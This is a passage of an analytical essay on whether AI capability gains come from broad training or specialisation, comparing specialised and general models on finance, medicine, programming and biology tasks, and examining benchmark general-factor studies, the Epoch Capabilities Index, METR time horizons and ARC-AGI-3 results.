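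Sutskever doesn't think that more computing alone will fix this. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected a new age of research from 2026. He thinks making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do. He has a commercial interest in this opinion because his company is betting on new research, just as developers with huge data centres have a commercial interest in the opposite opinion.

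Patel put his objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei answered that RL is no different from pre-training in this respect. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and did poorly on other kinds. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a wide range of web pages linked from Reddit. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path. It started with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming, and is now spreading to many other tasks, so he expects generalisation to increase again.

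He conceded that the amount of practice models need is puzzling, since pre-training takes trillions of tokens, far more text than any person reads. He guessed that this probably doesn't matter. He may be right if AGI is defined by performance, because a model that needs much more practice than a person can still qualify. It matters more for Patel's macrophages, where the laboratory may have only a few dozen slides for a model to learn from.

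There is some evidence that RL teaches strategies as well as particular skills. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a 2025 review, quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained on maths and programming puzzles learn to break problems into intermediate steps without being shown how, and to go back and try another approach. These strategies could be useful in almost any job. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly sides with Amodei on this point, arguing that trained skills often work on tasks outside the training set, though less well.

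But the comparison with GPT-2 overlooks how much harder it is to get broad training material for RL. Developers could collect web pages on almost every subject because people had already written them, but no one has written 400,000 office simulations with reliable graders. Some work is also hard to grade at all. A program can check whether a claim was paid, but it can't easily check whether a letter to a grieving customer was kind. If RL needs the same breadth as pre-training did, the subjects missing from its training may be the ones that are hardest to simulate.

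Patel also objects that pre-training improved along a smooth, well-measured curve, while he knew of no good public curve for RL. Tan's formula gives such a curve and fits closely, but only for mathematics. Amodei, however, needs a curve that shows performance on tasks outside the training set rising as developers train on more kinds of task.

### From small models to frontier training

None of the four transfer studies includes that curve. The controlled experiments with mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive questions trained each model on one domain at a time. Among the 18 existing models that Hu and colleagues tested, four had been trained on both mathematics and programming, and all four lost between 3.7 and 26.4 points of accuracy on the knowledge-intensive tests. This is weak evidence against broad training, because those were the only tests outside the four models' training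 domains, and transfer to them was weakest for all the models. Two domains are also too few to tell us much about training as broad as GPT-2's.

Differences in model size also make it harder to apply these results to frontier models, and the available trends conflict. Hu and colleagues found that gains within the training domain exceeded gains outside it by a wider margin in larger models. Huan and colleagues found that larger supervised models forgot less. On the tests that need little reasoning, one model family had an index of −166 at 7 billion parameters and −37 at 32 billion. Tan's models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, showed no useful transfer to programming or science.

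The amount and kind of training also differ. Huan's RL run lasted 140 updates, whereas frontier developers may now spend as much compute on RL as on pre-training. Sutskever said they spend more on RL, though he was going by what people say on Twitter. A mathematics problem has one answer and takes a few minutes, while a simulated office task may involve searching for files, noticing a mistake made an hour earlier and deciding when to stop. Practice at such tasks could transfer better or worse than practice at algebra.

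A frontier developer could settle much of this by deliberately leaving one subject out of training. Suppose it has 1,000 kinds of task, 50 of which concern insurance. It trains one copy of a model on 10 of the other kinds, another on 100 and another on all 950, with the same total compute, and tests each copy on insurance. If the insurance score climbs steadily as the number of kinds grows, Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 holds. If the score stays flat, the developer will have to keep adding skills one at a time. Outsiders can't run this test on a released model because they don't know which tasks the developer trained it on.

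They can try the model on their own work, which the developer is unlikely to have simulated. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of benchmark results, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. That fits Patel's view that good general training isn't enough for a particular job. It doesn't show that transfer has stalled, because a model can fall short of an employee and still be far better at unfamiliar work than models from a year earlier.

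## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

If broad training isn't enough for a particular job, a system built for that job should beat a general model at it. Sometimes it does, but general models have also overtaken specialists within months, including specialists from the same company. A specialist's lead can therefore be temporary, but if it lasts, the specialist may be doing something that general models still can't do, or can't do cheaply.

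### Finance and medicine

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced its own language model in March 2023. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters and was trained on a mixture of financial and general text. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), it significantly outperformed existing models on financial tasks and was competitive on some general tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. With no special financial training, GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on most of the public financial tests used to evaluate both models, although BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of companies and people in a document.

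GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger than Bloomberg's model, so this result doesn't show that training on financial text is useless. Training GPT-4 on Bloomberg's archive might well have improved it further. Bloomberg also had internal tests that outsiders couldn't run, and its private data may have helped most on those.

Later that year, a general model also outperformed specialist models in medicine. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Microsoft researchers compared GPT-4 with models such as Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. They gave GPT-4 no additional medical training and changed only how they prompted it, using a method called Medprompt.

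*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains that Medprompt combines three techniques. For each exam question, a program finds the most similar questions in a set of solved ones and shows them to GPT-4 as examples. The examples include reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, which encourages it to work step by step. GPT-4 then answers several times with the options in different orders, and the program combines the answers.

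With Medprompt, GPT-4 had the best results at the time on all nine sets of medical questions. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialised model and passed 90% for the first time. A GPT-4 score just over 90% would mean the specialised model had scored about 86%.

GPT-4 had some medical help, because the solved examples it was given were medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 also used a different base model, so the study doesn't separate the effect of medical tuning from the difference between Google's base model and OpenAI's. A version of GPT-4 tuned for medicine might have scored higher than both.

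### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reduces that problem by comparing models from one series. To enter the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI created o1-ioi by giving its reasoning model o1 extra RL on hard programming problems. Its engineers also designed a strategy for choosing which of the model's answers to submit. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, ran them on 256 test inputs and grouped those whose outputs matched. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants.

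o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Choosing the 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. So o1-ioi could often write a correct program, but the engineers' strategy couldn't reliably find it among the others.

The next general model, o3, scored 396 with the 50-submission limit. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing power. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to check a fast program by writing a second one that was slow but simple and comparing their answers, a procedure nobody had designed for it.

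OpenAI also ran the models on past contests from Codeforces, a programming competition website that gives contestants a rating.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The extra coding training added 134 points to o1's rating and the hand-built strategy added another 407. The strategy, which o3 did not need, therefore accounted for about three quarters of the specialised model's advantage.

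The comparison wasn't quite even, because OpenAI tested o3 on the IOI problems after the event, and o3 had more RL and newer training data than o1-ioi. Its RL surely also included a lot of programming. The result is therefore strong evidence that a hand-built strategy can become obsolete in under six months, but weak evidence that training on other subjects improves programming.

Google DeepMind made a similar change in mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it used two specialised systems: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a formal language, and AlphaGeometry 2. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model with extra time to reason, earned 35 points and a gold medal. It read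 the problems in ordinary English and finished within the contest's time limit. The comparison is imperfect because the problems differed between the two years and Google DeepMind had prepared Gemini with worked solutions and general advice about olympiad problems. An advantage of AlphaProof is that a computer can check its proofs automatically.

Harvey, which sells software to law firms, also announced in May 2025 that in less than a year, seven general models had overtaken the system it first tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. Harvey was reporting results from its own test, and it had a reason to praise the models because it was announcing at the time that customers could use models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI.

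### Proteins, weather and recommendations

Specialised systems are much harder to displace when the task isn't mainly about language. AlphaFold 2 predicts the 3D positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures determined by experiment, and it also uses related sequences from other species, because two positions in a protein that tend to mutate together probably touch. A language model may have been trained on thousands of papers about proteins, but those papers rarely include the atoms' coordinates.

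Weather forecasting has the same difficulty with inputs. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, starts from two descriptions of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one. It does this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast. Each description gives temperatures, winds and other quantities at many heights above about a million points on the Earth's surface. In its evaluation, GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, which simulates atmospheric physics, on about 90% of the measures.

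AlphaFold outperformed other protein programs and GraphCast outperformed a physics simulation, so neither result shows a specialised system beating a general AI model. A general model would more likely use such a program as a tool than replace it. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a life sciences plugin that connects the company's models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

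Recommender systems have an advantage over general models in data and an even larger one in cost. A general model has no record of which videos a particular person watched to the end. Even if a social network supplied that history, the model would be far too expensive to use. Suppose the network ranks 500 posts for each of a billion daily visits, and each post takes 100 tokens to describe. At $0.50 per million tokens, a low price for a capable language model, processing the descriptions alone would cost $25 million a day.

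### A coding specialist and its general successor

Most companies that want a specialised model no longer train one from scratch, as Bloomberg did. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a general open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pre-training, mostly on code, followed by RL in simulated sessions of the Cursor editor.

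| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Cursor ran all of these tests itself, except that it took Opus's Terminal-Bench score from the official leaderboard. CursorBench tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. A typical task has a short, vague description and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in the public SWE-bench tests.

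Composer 2's gain over Kimi shrinks as the tests become less like Cursor's own product, from 25 points on CursorBench to 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Moonshot reports that Kimi scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce the gain there to less than one point. Composer 2 didn't beat GPT-5.4 on any of the three tests. Its main advantage was price, at $0.50 per million input tokens compared with $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*.

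The training seems to have added programming ability, not just helped Composer use the ability it already had. During RL, Cursor tracked how often Composer succeeded on average and how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Both measures rose, whereas only the first would have risen if RL had just made Composer choose solutions it could already find. Cursor's main results are all for programming, so they don't show whether Composer got better or worse at anything else.

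This was also a much bigger project than the insurer's. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from Kimi. If that's right, Cursor used about three times the compute of the original training, which is nine times the amount at which the European Commission would start to treat it as the provider of a new model.

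In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model. It came within a point of Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench, according to handyai's *Model Drop*, but trailed GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, 69.3% to 82.7%. It cost less than a dollar per task on CursorBench, while its competitors cost up to eleven dollars, according to The Decoder (*Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*).

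Cursor then trained a general model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model Cursor built for more than software engineering. The training data included trillions of tokens from programmers' use of Cursor, and Cursor says the mixture was broader than Composer's. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* presents a later version for both programming and office work. Composer's data and team thus went into a general line of models, whereas o3 had made o1-ioi's strategy unnecessary.

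### OpenAI's model for biologists

Frontier developers also release specialised versions of their own models. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. It outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a test of research skills. An updated version combined the coding and tool use of GPT-5.5, a newer general model, with more training in subjects such as medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares this version with GPT-5.5 on three of OpenAI's own tests. Rosalind scored 27.5% to GPT-5.5's 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% to 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% to 55.8% in help with laboratory experiments.

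These leads are small compared with the progress of OpenAI's general models. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, the first Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while GPT-5.4 scored 73.2% and the older GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The general models gained 12 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and specialisation added 2 more. OpenAI may have trained its general models on biology too, so the 12 points may not all come from broader ability.

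OpenAI also keeps Rosalind separate to prevent biological misuse, so it offers the model only to organisations that pass a review. Rosalind followed GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version for computer security, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. A developer may release a specialised model just to control who uses a dangerous skill, so such a release is weak evidence that general training has stopped working in that subject.

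### Small models chosen for cost

A specialised model can be a better choice than a more capable general one if it does the task well enough and is much cheaper. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the work inside AI agents is repetitive and narrow, such as pulling a date out of an email or filling in a form. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters. They propose recording an agent's requests to a large model, sorting them into recurring tasks and fine-tuning a small model for each task. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

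They looked at three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 60%, 40% and 70% of the requests. These are the researchers' judgements, because they didn't build the replacements and test them. If a share r of requests goes to a model that is k times cheaper, the new bill as a fraction of the old one is

1 − r + r / k.

With r = 0.6 and k = 20, the bill falls to 43% of what it was. It would still be 40% if the small model were free. The real saving is probably smaller, because the requests that still need the large model tend to be long and difficult.

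Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a small model may not be cheaper to run than a large one. A large model that serves thousands of customers is in use all day, while a firm's own small model may sit idle most of the time and still need staff to maintain it. If its chips are in use a tenth as often, a tenfold cost advantage disappears. Belcak and colleagues accept that which model is cheaper depends on the case and is still an open question.

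Cost is a poor reason for our insurer to specialise. Its 3,000 claims a day come to about 1.5 million tokens, which would cost $7.50 a day at Opus 4.6's input price, or roughly $2,700 a year. A small model 20 times cheaper would save about $2,600 a year, but the engineers who build the sorter cost $180,000.

### When specialising pays

The insurer can still come out ahead if its sorter is more accurate. Specialising pays when

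N × (a × e + s) × t > b,

where N is the number of tasks a year, a is the extra share that the specialist gets right, e is the cost of an error, s is the saving on each task, t is the number of years before a general model catches up, and b is the cost of building the specialist. Suppose the sorter gets an extra 3% of claims right and each mistake costs $10 to fix. The insurer then gains about $331,000 a year, nearly all of it from accuracy, and recovers its $180,000 in six and a half months. If a general model catches up in four months, the insurer loses money.

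Four months isn't a pessimistic guess for programming. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and it scored 58.2 on CursorBench, up from 48.4. Composer 2 led Opus 4.6 by 3.1 points, so another 9.8-point gain would have eliminated its lead.

A specialised system keeps its lead longer when its training data is private. A general model cannot learn from the web which claims an insurer's staff sent for a fraud check. Data that is unusual but public protects the lead less. The weather records used to train GraphCast are largely public, so a frontier developer could train on them too. Its general model would still need a way to take in a million-point map of the atmosphere, and would have to use little enough computation to compete with GraphCast, which makes a forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

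A specialised model can also benefit from progress in general models. When a better open-weight model appears, the insurer can fine-tune it on the same labelled claims for about $94, plus some engineering time. BloombergGPT couldn't be updated so cheaply, because Bloomberg had trained the whole model itself. OpenAI took the cheaper approach with Rosalind, giving it GPT-5.5's improvements and then adding some biology. A specialised model can therefore stay slightly ahead for years, even though most of its improvement comes from the general model it is built on.

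### Profit without general progress

Customers pay for a product that is better, cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives, but the date of AGI depends on what the best general models can do. Cursor reportedly had more than $2 billion in annualised revenue when it released Composer 2.5, and SpaceX had announced plans to buy it for $60 billion, even though the earlier Composer 2 was no better than GPT-5.4 on any of its three published tests. Having its own model was valuable to Cursor because it buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also its competitors, and this limits what it can charge.

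The insurer could save $331,000 a year for a decade without its claims data reaching a frontier developer. Cursor's data did reach a developer of general models, but that may not have advanced the frontier either. Musk described Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Opus was by then no longer Anthropic's top model family. His description implies that Grok 4.5 had roughly caught up with models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

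## What benchmark scores show about general ability

When Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", he assumed that a single ranking could cover law, mathematics and programming. Results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, mostly support that assumption. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. This could mean that language models have something like general intelligence, or only that the leading developers train their models on all these subjects.

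### One number behind many scores

Psychologists first noticed this pattern in people. Someone with a large vocabulary also tends to have a good memory and to be good at spatial puzzles. Psychologists describe the pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores on many tests. The same calculation works for models, such as these four imaginary ones:

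| Model | Law | Maths | Programming | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 20 | −1.41 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 50 | −0.06 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | 0.06 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 80 | 1.41 |

General ability here is a weighted average of the three scores, measured in standard deviations from the average model. If we measure each test score in standard deviations too, then

score = loading × general ability + remainder.

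The loading is the correlation between a test and general ability, which in this example is 0.93 for law, 0.91 for maths and 1.00 for programming. For model B, the equation predicts a law score of 0.93 × (−0.06), or almost average. B's actual law score is 0.45 standard deviations above average, so the remainder is about 0.5, and B is better at law than expected from its general ability. General ability accounts for 90% of all the variation in this example, which is the average of the squared loadings.

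### How strong the factor is

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed the scores of 591 models from Hugging Face on 12 tests of reading, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. In people, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

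The factor may be stronger in models partly because the tests were more alike. All 12 used text, whereas a full intelligence test for people also covers spatial ability and memory. Many models on Hugging Face are also built from the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed those that looked like near-copies, mostly by comparing their results and names. But a hospital's model and a bank's model could have different names and still get nearly all their ability from the same Llama model, which would make their scores on different tests rise and fall together.

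*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, and the largest for only 33%. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, and a single score would hide this trade-off. The statistical fit was poor, however, as expected with only 29 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also described benchmark results with a few components rather than one. Within a family of models, these components rise by a steady amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor.

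Newer studies have mostly found one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives the highest figure, but for only 19 models and five tests, two of them in mathematics. It also gives inconsistent counts of the correlations it reports, so its figure deserves little weight.

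| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, 82% of variation together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor 66%, plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | one factor, 90% |

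The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between one-factor and three-factor results as a sign that researchers haven't yet met the conditions for this kind of analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most relevant abilities. Five similar tests will nearly always produce a stronger factor than 27 varied ones.

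### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are only informative for a few years. When a benchmark is new, almost every model scores near zero, and before long the best ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting models and benchmarks on the same scale. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

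predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer then finds the values that best match the real scores.

The difficulty of WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks one of two ways to complete a sentence, was fixed at 0 and its slope at 1. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%. GPT-5's is 2.65, which gives a predicted score of 93%. On a hypothetical harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the same difference in capability would raise the predicted score from 6% to 61%.

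The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At 14 points a year, a gain equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes about 17 months.

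A straight line on this index doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about the speed of progress need a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of ability, and that benchmark scales may only rank ability in the right order. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but warns that other things we care about may not rise in proportion. So the index is more reliable for ranking models than for judging how far apart they are.

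Even so, a single number predicts scores quite well: on benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what the number leaves out, using a separate analysis of recent benchmarks. The main component accounted for about half the variation, and only one other was distinguishable from chance, and only barely. Models that scored high on this second component were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at interpreting images and at very hard mathematics. An Epoch researcher named it "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

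Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agents, but its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as slight evidence that skills don't carry over freely from one domain to another. In May 2026, Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude's results in each subject with its general score and found that the difference between programming and mathematics persisted. But the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, closer than those of earlier Claude models.

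### Why scores rise together

A general factor describes how models differ but doesn't explain why. Epoch AI suggests two possible explanations, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one with unrelated work, which they do because customers want models that can do everything.

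The table of imaginary models could come from either world. Suppose the four models belong to four companies, each with separate teams for law, maths and programming. Company A gives each team $1 million, B and C give each team about $4 million, and D gives each team $16 million. No team's work helps any other team. D's model would still be the best at all three subjects and A's the worst. A statistician would find a general factor that accounts for most of the variation.

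Time produces the same effect. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that law and programming scores have a correlation of 0.8, and that each has a correlation of 0.85 with release date. After we remove the effect of release date, the correlation between them is

(0.8 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.28.

A drop like this wouldn't show that general ability is an illusion, since newer models might be better at everything because they have more of it. The number of parameters, which accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in general ability in Ilić and Gignac's data, is similarly ambiguous. Larger models might have more general ability, or just more room for separate skills.

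One way to check whether developers train for particular tests is to compare benchmarks whose results they have published with benchmarks whose results they haven't. Ho and colleagues did this for frontier developers and found that models seemed more capable on the published benchmarks by the equivalent of only two or three months of progress, a difference that could have been due to chance. This counts against the idea that developers simply train for particular tests. But a developer that trains heavily on mathematics in general will do well on both published and unpublished mathematics benchmarks, so the comparison can't distinguish a deep world from a contingent one.

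Another approach is to remove one ability statistically and see what remains. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that a common factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores on creative tasks in six domains. The factor remained after the researchers removed the variation that scores on a letter-puzzle reasoning test could predict. They concluded that creativity is more than reasoning. But one set of letter puzzles is an imperfect measure of general ability, so the remaining variation probably still reflected some of it.

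Training experiments are better evidence than correlations because they change one thing at a time. In the experiments with mathematics, the gains in other subjects were uneven and mostly small, which fits a contingent world. The results of pre-training seem to fit a deep world better, since models that had only learned to predict web text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The most likely answer is a mixture, in which pre-training provides a broad base and developers then pay for much of the improvement in each subject separately. Scores would then keep rising together as long as developers could afford to work on everything.

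Ilić and Gignac are cautious about their result for a different reason. They think the factor might reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned from training, rather than intelligence, which requires handling something new. Chollet similarly distinguishes skill from the ability to acquire it.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean that models are close to AGI, because it is calculated from differences among models, not from a comparison with people. Suppose the four imaginary models take a fourth test, learning an unfamiliar game, and all score zero. Scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything, so the statistician has to leave the test out. The factor still accounts for 90% of the variation in the other three tests, although every model lacks an ability that AGI would need.

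### Time horizons in different fields

METR measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. On METR's main tests, which cover software, machine learning and computer security, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and possibly every four months from 2024.

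METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields. In an early version of this work, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about a hundredth of those for software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, other fields show similar exponential growth from different starting points, and horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably differ by several orders of magnitude. For a model with a 16-hour horizon in software, a horizon 1,000 times shorter would be about a minute.

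Such gaps would stay open for years if the fields improved at similar rates. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. If both fields double every four months, the weaker one takes about 27 months to reach the stronger one's present level. If both double every seven months, it takes nearly four years. In either case, the stronger field will have advanced another hundredfold by then. A forecast of AGI based on software results alone could therefore be several years too early.

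The horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR also compares the models with people who have little background knowledge of the job, such as new employees or outside contractors. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what the insurer's most experienced adjuster does in a day.

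### Learning new games

ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of ARC tests, measures something closer to his idea of intelligence. A model starts a simple game without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve essentially all of the games. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), the newsletter writer Alberto contrasted the success of OpenAI's latest models in research mathematics with GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on these games. That was still about 18 times the score of GPT-5.5, released three months earlier.

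| Model | ARC Prize's standard setup | With the developer's settings for keeping context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses a standard setup to compare different companies' models on equal terms. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this setup deletes Astra's reasoning after every move. In the run that scored 99.9%, Astra kept its reasoning between moves. The 62.7% from the standard setup is therefore the better figure for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% is better for comparing it with people, who remember what they have just tried. In the 99.9% run, Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of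 the levels.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on OpenAI's own software, which rival developers can't use. Chollet had addressed a similar dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out software built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's API customers. Letting a model keep its own reasoning seems fair by that standard, since the model still has to discover the rules itself. The settings can't explain all of the progress, because OpenAI's score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

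ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The scores also don't show how Astra got so good at the games. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, the result fits Chollet's view that developers have to supply each ability. If OpenAI didn't, broad training produced an ability that earlier models almost completely lacked, as Sutton would expect.

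### Whether abilities are becoming more even

The evidence is mixed on whether models' abilities are becoming more even. Their weakness at unfamiliar games largely disappeared within months, and Claude's gap in mathematics may be closing. But the similar growth rates METR found suggest that other gaps are not shrinking as models improve.

Raw benchmark scores can't settle this. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam. Office work looks like the weaker area, but whether 41.4% is poor or excellent depends on how well people would do on the same test.

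Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch scales each of them to match the general index, so they can't show whether the two subjects are improving at the same rate. They can identify a model that is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, but not a weakness that all models share.

The choice of benchmarks also makes models look uneven. Researchers have little reason to build a test that every model passes, and Epoch AI suspects that tests get the most attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers keep dropping solved benchmarks and adding unsolved ones, models will look as uneven in 2030 as they do now, however much they improve.

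Researchers could get better data by giving a fixed set of tests to people and to each new generation of models. The tests could reasonably be based on the ten abilities in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Suppose one model ranks at the 95th percentile of adults in mathematics, the 80th in reading and the 10th in storing new memories, and its successor ranks at the 99th, 90th and 50th. The gap between best and worst abilities has shrunk from 85 points to 49, so the newer model is more even. Percentiles bunch together near the top, so researchers would also need a measure without a ceiling, such as time horizons. They would have to keep the questions secret, because a developer that trained on them could make a model look more even without making it more general.

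## How commercial applications speed or slow frontier research

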